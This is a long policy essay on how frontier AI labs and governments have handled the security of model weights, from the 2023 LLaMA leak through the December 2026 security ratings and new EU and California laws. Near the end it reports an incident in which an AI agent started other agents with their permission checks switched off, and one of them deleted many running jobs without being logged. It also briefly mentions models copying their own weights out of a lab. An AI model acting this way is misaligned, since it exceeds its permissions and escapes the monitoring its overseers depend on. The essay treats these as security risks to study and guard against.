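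LLaMA was also well below the frontier. Meta reported that the largest version scored 63.4 per cent on MMLU. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 11 days after the leak, scored 86.4 per cent. At the $1.50 per GPU-hour that Gade and colleagues used, the 13B model would have cost about $200,000 to train, and Meta had published a paper on its methods. A government that wanted a model like this could have made one. Meta had no lead to lose, so the leak couldn't test Karnofsky's fear that a theft would wipe out a careful lab's lead.

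Even the leak's ordinary effects are hard to isolate, because Meta released Llama 2 only 137 days later. After that, anyone who wanted to misuse a Meta model could legally download a better one. Later harm from open models and later research using them are therefore weak evidence of the leak's effects.

The leak's largest effect may have been on Meta. The Google researcher argued that Meta gained from having outsiders build on its technology, and this benefit could have encouraged the company to publish Llama 2. But Meta had promoted LLaMA as part of its commitment to open science before the leak, so it might have published Llama 2 anyway. Its takedown requests suggest only that in March it was not yet ready to release the weights to everyone.

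## Whether the warnings shaped company and government policy in 2023

On 21 July 2023, three days after publishing the weights of Llama 2, Meta joined six other companies in promising the White House to protect the weights of their unreleased models. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a policy that tied security to how dangerous a model was, President Biden had ordered developers to report how they guarded their weights, and the British government had issued guidance on the subject. Only Anthropic's policy set a standard for defence against states, and that standard did not yet apply to any model.

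People who had issued the warnings advised on some of these documents. Their influence is fairly clear at Anthropic but harder to establish elsewhere, because companies and officials had other reasons to care about model weights.

### Weights as trade secrets

The seven companies, which included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, they would give access only to staff whose jobs required it, set up a program to detect insider threats, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. The insider program had to be consistent with how each company already protected its most valuable trade secrets, whereas Ladish and Heim had wanted strategically important companies to be about as secure as national governments.

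The White House commitment on protecting model weights mentioned insiders but not foreign states. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note on the commitments, mentioned adversaries when explaining why weights are valuable. The commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, so Meta could sign it and continue publishing models.

The companies also agreed to establish or join a forum for sharing information about emerging risks and threats, according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. Muehlhauser had asked for an antitrust exemption to make such cooperation easier, but a voluntary agreement could not provide one.

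Four days later, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed much stronger protection, at "levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its main recommendation was two-party control, under which nobody would have standing access to the systems that train and run frontier models. An employee who needed access would have to give a colleague a business reason and get time-limited approval.

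Nevo's later example of 50 employees, each 98 per cent trustworthy, shows why this helps. There is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them is disloyal, but only about a 26 per cent chance that at least two are, and those two would still have to find each other. The benefit is smaller in practice, because a disloyal employee may be able to trick an honest colleague into approving a request.

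Anthropic also wanted labs to follow two existing standards for secure software, which would let anyone trace a deployed model back to the company that built it. It suggested that the US government make these practices a condition of its contracts with AI and cloud companies. Because most labs rent their computers from American cloud companies, such a rule could affect much of the industry without a new law. Anthropic thought the government might eventually need to make security compulsory.

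This was close to what Muehlhauser had proposed in April, and firmer than Karnofsky's advice that governments encourage investment in security. But Anthropic described the attackers only as "highly resourced malicious cyber actors", which presumably includes states. It also said that it was still implementing its own recommendations.

### Security that rises with danger

In September Anthropic published its first scaling policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain protections for a model's weights.

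| Level | Which models | Security required | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities | Protection from opportunistic attackers | In force for Claude 2, Anthropic's best model |
| ASL-3 | Those that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of copying themselves unaided | Non-state attackers are unlikely to succeed, and states can't succeed "without significant expense" | In preparation |
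| ASL-4 | Undefined, but perhaps those that have become the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons | Theft is "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with help from many employees and the model itself | A sketch |

Anthropic planned to test its models during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and improvements in training methods. It set the thresholds low enough that effective compute would have to grow about sixfold more before a model became as dangerous as the next level described. If a model reached a threshold before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If a model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down access to the weights, and its senior executives would consider deleting them.

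The reasoning behind Anthropic's policy was very similar to that of the writers who had warned about security. Anthropic worried about theft by a "malicious or careless actor", and Karnofsky had feared carelessness most in a thief. When deciding how much security a model needed, Anthropic ignored the model's trained refusals, because it thought a thief could almost certainly remove them for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training. Palisade's experiments with Llama 2, published soon afterwards, supported this view.

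The policy promised little protection against state attackers. Claude 2 was at ASL-2, so a foreign intelligence service could have stolen it without Anthropic breaking any promise. Anthropic argued that merely possessing a model of that kind did not pose a significant risk. At ASL-3 it aimed only to make theft expensive for states and did not say how expensive. Karnofsky had defended this modest goal that July, and Wiblin's objection that a state might happily pay a billion dollars applies to it. The ASL-3 standard also did not cover attacks by about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state.

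The timetable was also a problem. Anthropic thought the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant within a year or two, and that the security for ASL-4 would probably take "multiple years of advance planning". But it promised only to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Unless Anthropic began work on security against state attackers well before it had to, that security probably wouldn't be ready in time.

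#### The template behind the policy

Anthropic had designed its policy with help from ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and was later renamed METR. A week after the policy came out, ARC Evals published a general account of such policies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Its main example was a model that could help people make biological weapons. ARC Evals wrote that before building such a model, a developer should be confident that no malicious actor could steal the weights. A developer that found it already had one, and lacked that confidence, should secure the weights as well as it could and build no more such models until its security was good enough.

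Read literally, this is stricter than Anthropic's ASL-3, because "no malicious actors" includes states. But ARC Evals also wrote that a developer could continue if it could prevent misuse and "ensure security against theft from terrorists", so ARC Evals may have had weaker attackers in mind.

ARC Evals also wanted security to stop a sufficiently capable model from copying its own weights out of the lab. The 2022 essay had raised this risk indirectly, with its example of a researcher who trusts a Docker container to hold a dangerous model, but most of the warnings were about human thieves.

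The account included an exception for a developer that believed other companies' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. That developer might continue in some circumstances, provided it told its employees, board and government that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's argument about careful labs losing their lead makes such an exception hard to avoid, but the exception also means that inadequate security would not always stop a lab.

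#### OpenAI's version

In October, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023) asked what malicious people would do with its model weights if they stole them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, rated models as low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act independently. If a model reached "high" on any of these, or OpenAI expected it to, the company would strengthen its security to stop anyone from bypassing the model's safeguards by copying it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI based this security requirement on how dangerous the model was without its safeguards.

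The framework left OpenAI's security team to decide how much protection was enough. OpenAI wrote that it "might" need to limit access to a list of named people, or run the model only in restricted environments. In one hypothetical example, a model had become so persuasive that OpenAI had to protect it from "relevant actors", probably including foreign disinformation groups. Some such groups work for states, but OpenAI did not specify how difficult or expensive it should be for a state to steal a model. It promised to have the defences ready in time, but did not say it would stop training if they were late.

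OpenAI also depended on another company's security. In October it told the British government that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A Chinese group had broken into Microsoft's email service that year. There is no sign that the group reached any weights, but a lab that shared its weights with a partner could protect them from state-backed hackers only if the partner could too.

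### What governments asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report who owned and held the weights, how they protected the weights physically and from hackers, and how they protected training from "sophisticated threats".

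The order set no minimum level of security, so a lab could have complied by truthfully reporting that its defences were poor. Muehlhauser had asked for a requirement to protect the models and a licensing system to enforce it. The order did address the protection of models during training, which also concerned him, and officials who read the reports would have learned which labs were badly defended.

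Until the government wrote a more detailed definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The A100, a chip then widely used for training, can do at most 312 trillion operations per second. At an average of 40 per cent of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 220 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 per hour that Gade and colleagues used, this would cost about $330 million, a third of the billion dollars in Muehlhauser's example. Still, outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of the threshold, so the order probably covered no language model on the market.

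The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The UK government asked for more kinds of protection but required none. Its *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), published just before the country's AI Safety Summit in November, described itself as a "potential menu" for leading labs. It listed eight groups of security practices, including supplier checks, incident plans, and screening for everyone with access to a company's assets. Ladish and Heim had recommended background checks and warned about suppliers. The guidance also noted that someone might steal a model before its developer had applied important safeguards, a risk central to Karnofsky's case. It named hostile states only as one example of a threat a company might identify.

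### Which requests appeared

The table compares the writers' main requests with the 2023 documents.

| Request | Where it appeared | How strong it was |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to weights | White House commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI | Voluntary |
| Keep out state attackers | Anthropic | Make theft expensive for states, but only for future models |
| Protect models during training | Anthropic, ARC Evals, the US order | Voluntary, except for the duty to report |
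| Screen staff | UK government | Optional |
| Share threat information | White House commitments, Anthropic | Voluntary, with no antitrust exemption |
| Prevent copying through a model's outputs | Anthropic | Monitoring of customers' use, with no export controls |
| Require strong security by law | None, though Anthropic said it might become appropriate | The US order required only reports |
| License frontier developers | None | |

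The most successful requests were those a company could meet by itself. Requests that needed Congress, such as licensing and the antitrust exemption, made no progress, and none of the provisions on model weights came with public money for defensive security research. Voluntary promises also don't solve the incentive problem Ladish described, because a company that doesn't care about the wider harm from theft can promise less.

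### How to tell influence from coincidence

Companies protect valuable secrets whether or not anyone warns them, so a promise to guard model weights is weak evidence that the warnings worked. A promise is much stronger evidence if it is expensive to keep and has little point unless theft endangers other people.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab influenced by the warnings has a 90 per cent chance of promising to protect its weights, and a lab not influenced by them has an 80 per cent chance. Someone who first thinks influence is 50 per cent likely should raise that estimate to only 53 per cent after seeing the promise. Now suppose an influenced lab has a 30 per cent chance of promising to stop training when its security is too weak, and any other lab has a 3 per cent chance. Seeing that promise should raise the same person's estimate from 50 to 91 per cent.

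Anthropic promised to stop training, and said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to. A business that saw its weights only as a trade secret would have no reason to consider deleting them if it couldn't guard them well enough. But Anthropic's founders already feared an AI catastrophe, so they might have made the same promise even if nobody had published an essay about security. The 3 per cent in the example is probably too low for a company like that.

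The timing also does little to show whether the warnings shaped policy, because ChatGPT, the LLaMA leak, and Karnofsky's and Muehlhauser's lists all appeared between November 2022 and April 2023. The 2022 essay came earlier, but none of the company or government documents cites it. If the warnings had an effect, it probably came more from advice given by the writers and their colleagues than from strangers reading the essays.

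### The people behind the documents

Karnofsky is the clearest link between the warnings and company policy. ARC Evals thanked him for help with "framing and language". In its account, it warned that "cautious" developers might slow down while "incautious" ones rushed ahead, the same two words Karnofsky had used in his essays. ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the intellectual content, so the idea was not mainly Karnofsky's. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice", and OpenAI linked to ARC Evals' account in its own framework as an example of useful work by others.

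In 2026 Karnofsky took responsibility for emphasising the security of weights. This is the best direct testimony that someone who gave the warnings affected a company's policy. He was explaining why the emphasis had been partly a mistake, so he had little reason to exaggerate his role.

Anthropic had other ties to the writers. Ladish and Ben Mann had run its security in 2022, and Mann had commented on a draft of the essay. Muehlhauser sat on the board, which had to approve changes to the scaling policy. There is no public record of what he said about the policy.

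Warnings also reached Anthropic through RAND. The company wrote that it had developed its ASL-3 security measures in consultation with the RAND team, whose report was still unpublished. RAND released its interim report later that autumn. According to VentureBeat, RAND described about 40 distinct ways to steal weights and stressed that attackers were already using such methods. Nevo told VentureBeat that labs were not on track to protect their weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years. The report gave labs and officials a more detailed list of dangers than any of the essays had.

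In their 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues thanked Karnofsky, Heim and Jason Matheny, RAND's president, for help that included editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Given the report's date, some of that help may have come too late to affect the 2023 policies. The experts they consulted included Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina, the heads of security at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser on cybersecurity.

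Fourteen of RAND's 32 interviewees were senior staff at frontier AI companies, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. If a lab's policy matches RAND's recommendations, the lab may have taken RAND's advice, or RAND may have written down what the lab was already doing. For example, Anthropic recommended two-party control in July and said that large technology companies already used it widely.

Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky and Muehlhauser worked, had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's support for the warnings was therefore not fully independent of the people who had issued them. Nevo and colleagues wrote only that "gifts from RAND supporters" had paid for their study of weights. The reported funding doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy paid for the study or had any say in its findings.

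### Other reasons to protect weights

Commercial interest could explain nearly all the security terms in the White House commitments. Frontier models had become very expensive, and the commitments described model weights as intellectual property and trade secrets. All seven companies signed, including Meta, whose chief executive later argued that keeping models closed wouldn't stop spies.

Clinton gave VentureBeat a different motive. He said Anthropic cared much more about keeping powerful technology from people who might misuse it than about protecting valuable intellectual property, which people assumed was the reason. He spent almost half his time protecting that one file. The promise to pause training makes his account more believable, though a head of security would naturally prefer to describe his work as serving the public.

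Governments became interested when they did because of ChatGPT. The essays had been public for months or years without any visible response from the White House. In May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies met Vice President Harris at the White House. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* presents the July commitments as the result of the administration's concern about AI. The publicity around ChatGPT may have led officials to look for advice, which the writers already had. In that case, the warnings would have shaped the content of the policies but not caused governments to act.

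In August, RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023) used the LLaMA leak as an example to argue that the danger of a stolen or leaked model wasn't hypothetical. The leak could have prompted the White House's interest in weights even without the essays. The promise to store weights securely and reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", which Anthropic repeated in its own policy, fits a concern about leaks at least as well as one about espionage.

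American officials were also already worried about China. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reports that Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that China might try to steal leading companies' models. Neuberger said that the government had already briefed the labs on cybersecurity. Officials had decades of experience with Chinese industrial espionage and could recognize the risk without reading about it in a forum post.

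### The case for each organisation

#### Anthropic

There is strong evidence that the warnings influenced the company. People who had issued them worked there, sat on its board or helped develop the type of policy it adopted. Its scaling policy also included requirements that commercial interest doesn't explain well, and it was the only document that year to specify how hard theft by states should be.

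Anthropic was partly acting on its own beliefs rather than giving in to outsiders, since DasSarma was an employee there while warning about lab security. The public essays may have added little to what the staff were already telling one another. If someone at Anthropic described a security measure that the company had rejected but then adopted because of one of the essays, that would be good evidence of a larger effect.

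#### OpenAI

There is moderate evidence that the warnings indirectly affected the form of OpenAI's framework. The framework came out three months after Anthropic's policy, acknowledged ARC Evals' work, and used the same basic method of tying protection to dangerous abilities. That method came from the circle that included Karnofsky.

The evidence that the warnings affected OpenAI's defences is weak. OpenAI (2025) said it had begun investing in security years before it launched ChatGPT or its API. The API opened in June 2020, so if OpenAI is right, the investment came before almost all the warnings. Karnofsky could have raised the subject privately while he was on OpenAI's board, but he has not publicly said that he did. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to protect the models behind the most popular AI product in the world.

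#### Google DeepMind

The case that the warnings shaped Google's policy in 2023 is weak. Google signed the White House commitments, but DeepMind did not publish its own scaling policy until May 2024. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper led by DeepMind researchers, listed "appropriate security" among the goals of testing for dangerous abilities. At least some people at DeepMind therefore agreed with the warnings before the White House commitments.

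But Google had rebuilt its internal network after the Chinese break-in that it disclosed in January 2010. That experience is a more likely source of DeepMind's security than an essay by two people who had never worked there. Bolina's contribution to RAND's study suggests that DeepMind was giving security advice as well as receiving it. This grade could rise if DeepMind's security staff described what changed in 2022 and 2023.

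#### The US government

The evidence that the warnings shaped the July commitments is weak. Officials' fear of China, the attention that followed ChatGPT and the companies' interest in protecting their property are enough to explain the security terms, which contain nothing specific to the essays.

There is moderate evidence that the warnings shaped the October order. Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in writing the order's reporting requirements, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. Matheny had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House before he moved to RAND in 2022, so he knew the people involved. If the report is right, an organisation with close ties to Karnofsky and Heim helped produce the year's only binding rule on protecting model weights.

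Anthropic may also have influenced the order. In July it encouraged the government to extend its secure software framework to AI model development, and the order required the government's standards institute to write an AI supplement to that framework. This could be a coincidence, since the institute was already responsible for the framework and AI was an obvious addition.

Whoever was responsible, the government adopted the mildest version of what the writers wanted. In its order, it asked labs to describe their defences but didn't require them to make improvements. Drafts of the order might show whether anyone inside the government had proposed a minimum standard that was rejected.

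## How lab security has changed since 2023

Since 2023, the leading labs have become harder for criminals to steal from, but none has shown that it can keep out a determined state. OpenAI and Anthropic have probably risen less than one level on RAND's security scale in almost three years, while their models have become far more useful to anyone who steals them.

### Where the labs stood in 2024

In his February 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. A lab at that level could stop a lone professional hacker, but a criminal gang might still get in. Ladish had left Anthropic in 2022, so his inside knowledge was already out of date.

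Gladstone AI, a company that advises US agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs that year and reached a harsher conclusion. The Washington Times (2024) reported that some top labs had "pitiful" protection against espionage. People who agree to talk about their employer's weaknesses are probably more worried than their colleagues, so their accounts are better evidence that some staff were alarmed than of how secure the average lab was.

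RAND's full study, published in May 2024, listed urgent measures that frontier labs had not yet fully adopted, but it did not rate individual companies. It recommended that labs keep every copy of their model weights on a few guarded systems, give fewer people access to the weights, watch for disloyal staff, and hire outsiders to attack the lab as a real adversary would. RAND thought a lab could do all this in about a year if it made the work a priority.

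SL5 would take much longer because it depended on things nobody had built, such as hardware that would let people query a model but never release its weights, and a fully isolated network on which researchers could still do their jobs. RAND thought some of this might take about five years, and that labs would need help from the national security agencies. A lab that started at once would therefore have been ready around mid-2029. In February 2026, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of needing protection from state-backed theft within two years. If that protection means SL5, even a lab that started at once might be a year late.

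### People, offices and money

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the size of its security team or its security budget, so outsiders can't check how close their security budgets come to a third of total spending, the share Ladish guessed SL5 would take. The companies have published only scattered figures. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI raised its top reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, a tenth of what Ladish thought a zero-day for the Chrome browser might fetch.

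Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the largest published effort. In early April 2026, the security team began directing a company-wide drive that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily stopped training models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

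Four years earlier, by Ladish's account, two people had looked after Anthropic's security part-time. The drive is also the clearest case of a lab making the kind of sacrifice that he and Heim had asked for, since the lab gave up some speed for security. But the transfers were temporary, and some of the 150 engineers were working on reliability or privacy.

The drive also added protections that Anthropic had lacked. The company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services prove their identity to one another, and retired old shared systems. It also reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. In July 2023 Anthropic had recommended that nobody at a frontier lab should have standing access to the systems that train and run its models, a standard it was apparently still working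 towards almost three years later.

Labs have also begun to prepare for human spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and closed-off areas in its offices, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, the former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

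Unlike most of the 2022 essay's advice, these measures would be rather pointless unless a lab expected a foreign intelligence service to take an interest in it. Anthropic evidently expects this. In its filing for a stock-market listing, which Constantin quotes, the company told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they joined. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but Anthropic said the false applications had already happened.

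### What the companies now promise

#### Anthropic

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 standard for the first time. (ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.) Anthropic did this as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3. The company said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

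By then Anthropic had narrowed the standard. In the 2023 version, states were not supposed to be able to steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense. The October 2024 version excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, for example with new kinds of attack or by recruiting an insider. It still covered states that used broad, untargeted methods, but a state that wanted a frontier model would be unlikely to limit itself to those.

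A few days before the activation, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The company considered this a minor change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, was less sure, because Anthropic had not said how many employees this covered or which systems it meant.

His objection seems right. An employee with access to those systems can steal the weights much more easily than one without it, so a standard that excludes such employees leaves out the hardest part of the insider problem. Anthropic was at least open about the exclusion, which let outsiders object to it.

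Anthropic's 2026 policy, which dropped the implied commitment to pause, includes a plan for research on stronger defences. According to the policy as quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company intends to fund and complete "moonshot R&D for security" aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Because this is a promise to do research, a lab could keep it even if the research failed. thezvi also notes that the security of the weights is still at ASL-3.

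#### OpenAI

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A model that reaches the "high" level of danger now needs security controls such as layered defences, tight access management and independent audits. In July 2025 OpenAI first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as having high capability in biology, so those controls applied to it.

OpenAI's framework lists kinds of control but does not specify which attackers they must stop. This makes it harder to enforce than Anthropic's standard, which clearly excludes targeted state operations. OpenAI committed to halting development of models at the "critical" level until it had worked out what security would be sufficient. That commitment is strict on paper, but it leaves open whether sufficient security would have to keep out a state.

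#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The February 2025 version used RAND's security levels directly. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels, up to about SL4, for models that could greatly speed up AI research or carry it out alone.

SL2 is surprisingly low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since SL2 is not meant to stop a criminal gang. Google's actual defences may be much better than its stated minimum. It employs many security specialists and has treated state hackers as a threat since the break-in it disclosed in 2010.

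Google also recommended these levels to the whole industry, arguing that one company's security does little good if its competitors guard similar models poorly. That is true of misuse, because a thief can go to the weakest lab. The argument is weaker for a lab with a long lead, since a thief could not get an equally good model anywhere else. It also gives every lab a reason to wait for the others, the problem Ladish called a tragedy of the commons.

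### What Anthropic says about itself

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, with an appendix on the security of their weights. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days are out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently withstand such attackers.

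This admission is the best single piece of evidence on the original warning. In 2022 Ladish and Heim had to ask readers to take their word that the labs' security was insufficient. Four years later, one of the two or three leading labs has said publicly that a state could probably beat its defences, even though this was embarrassing to say just before selling shares to the public. Its claim about its competitors is less certain, since it presumably has no access to their systems.

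The appendix lists ten controls, several of which resemble the defences on RAND's list. Two people must approve access to the weights, data can leave only at a limited rate, and only approved programs can run. Staff sign in with hardware keys, and anyone with privileged access to the cloud systems must verify their identity every hour. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten controls without revealing which six. The company may have good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how well most of the controls work.

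Anthropic also expected the job to get harder, for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some of whom have less mature security than others, so there are more places to attack.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps the attackers who use them.
- The company is making it harder to get at its models in other ways, by checking customers' identities and blocking distillation, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

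The last of these is a side effect that the early warnings missed. Muehlhauser wanted limits on distillation as well as strong protection for weights, and both still make sense. But distilling a model is easier than stealing its weights, so a lab that blocks distillation should expect more attempts to steal them.

Another incident in the report shows how far daily practice can differ from a list of controls. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of running jobs. Nobody was logging or monitoring this activity, and Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent made an honest mistake but has no record to confirm that.

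No weights left the company, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. But a human spy using the same employee's account might also have gone unrecorded, and would have avoided deleting anything. According to ai.rud.is, monitoring of AI agents still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below SL3, and *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating. Reuters could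 not independently verify the Financial Times report.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the two labs protect themselves, told the paper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, which she called "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor". Anne Neuberger, the former White House adviser, thought the companies were spending too little on security for the risks they described, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Neuberger is well placed to judge, but she was one of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study, so her view is not entirely independent of RAND's scale.

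Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times had described the assessments. According to Faisal, the company said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a serious limitation, because an outsider can read a lab's policies, interview current or former staff and look for exposed computers, but can't check whether two people approve each request for the weights. The reviewers could have missed good defences as well as weaknesses.

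However, the objection affects only part of the finding. Whether Anthropic is slightly below SL3 or fully at it depends on details that an outsider could easily get wrong. But Anthropic had already written in August that it couldn't withstand a targeted state operation, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on those details.

Anthropic's exclusions also make Rosen's wording plausible. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but ASL-3 leaves out the employees who could most easily reach the weights. A lab that did only what ASL-3 requires would therefore probably fall short of SL3 on that point. Anthropic might do more than its standard requires, but six of its ten controls have caveats that nobody outside the company can read.

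OpenAI has published no comparable statement about which attackers could defeat its security, and it didn't immediately respond to requests for comment on the Financial Times report. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from a small Indian firm had broken into the company, which makes a rating much above SL3 hard to believe.

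*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wanted labs to isolate their systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. She accepted that this could slow model development. She also wanted the government to give labs classified threat assessments and help from its own specialists. DasSarma, Ladish and RAND had said much the same between 2022 and 2024, so the Financial Times report did not lead to a new list of remedies. The labs have known roughly what to do for at least two years. The remaining obstacles are the cost, slower development and the measures that nobody has invented yet.

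### What the law requires

In 2023 no law required a lab to protect its weights to any particular standard. The European Union and California have since passed laws on the subject, but neither law explicitly requires a lab to be able to stop a national government from stealing its weights.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

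"Adequate" is largely defined in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A March 2025 draft had called for security of at least RAND's SL3. Under the final code, each company instead sets its own security goal and names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for states, and "other expected threat actors".

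A regulator could argue that states belong in that last group. Anthropic would struggle to reply that it didn't expect them, because it has warned its investors about state-backed pressure on its staff. The code's reference to insiders could also be a problem for a company whose standard excludes sophisticated insiders. But no regulator appears to have ruled publicly on either point, and a company could answer that the legal minimum can't be a level of security that no lab has achieved.

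The code also exempts a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing the worse model. It also means the duty to protect weights covers fewer models as open-weight models improve.

#### California

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to protect them against theft, taking account of "advanced persistent threats", a term security specialists use mostly for state hackers.

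A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

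The law sets no minimum, so a company can comply by publishing a modest standard and meeting it. Anthropic openly excludes state attackers from its standard, which is presumably lawful for this reason. The law may still be useful, because a company takes a risk if it promises more security than it has.

Its rule on reporting incidents has a larger gap. A developer must tell the state's emergency office about stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and used it quietly would cause no traceable injury, so this rule would not require the lab to report the theft, even if the lab had noticed it.

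#### Washington

Congress has not passed a law that sets a minimum level of security for model weights. President Trump ended the duty to report on weight protection in January 2025, when he rescinded President Biden's order. A few days before leaving office, the Biden administration had also issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with those controls, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them.

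The new administration still regards theft as a threat. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and disloyal insiders, and called for technical standards for high-security data centres. In its defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for companies that supply it with AI, which must cover theft among other risks. Anthropic had suggested in 2023 that the government use its contracts in this way. The framework is the most promising of the federal measures, since a lab that wants military business would have to accept the conditions, but it would not bind a lab willing to forgo that business.

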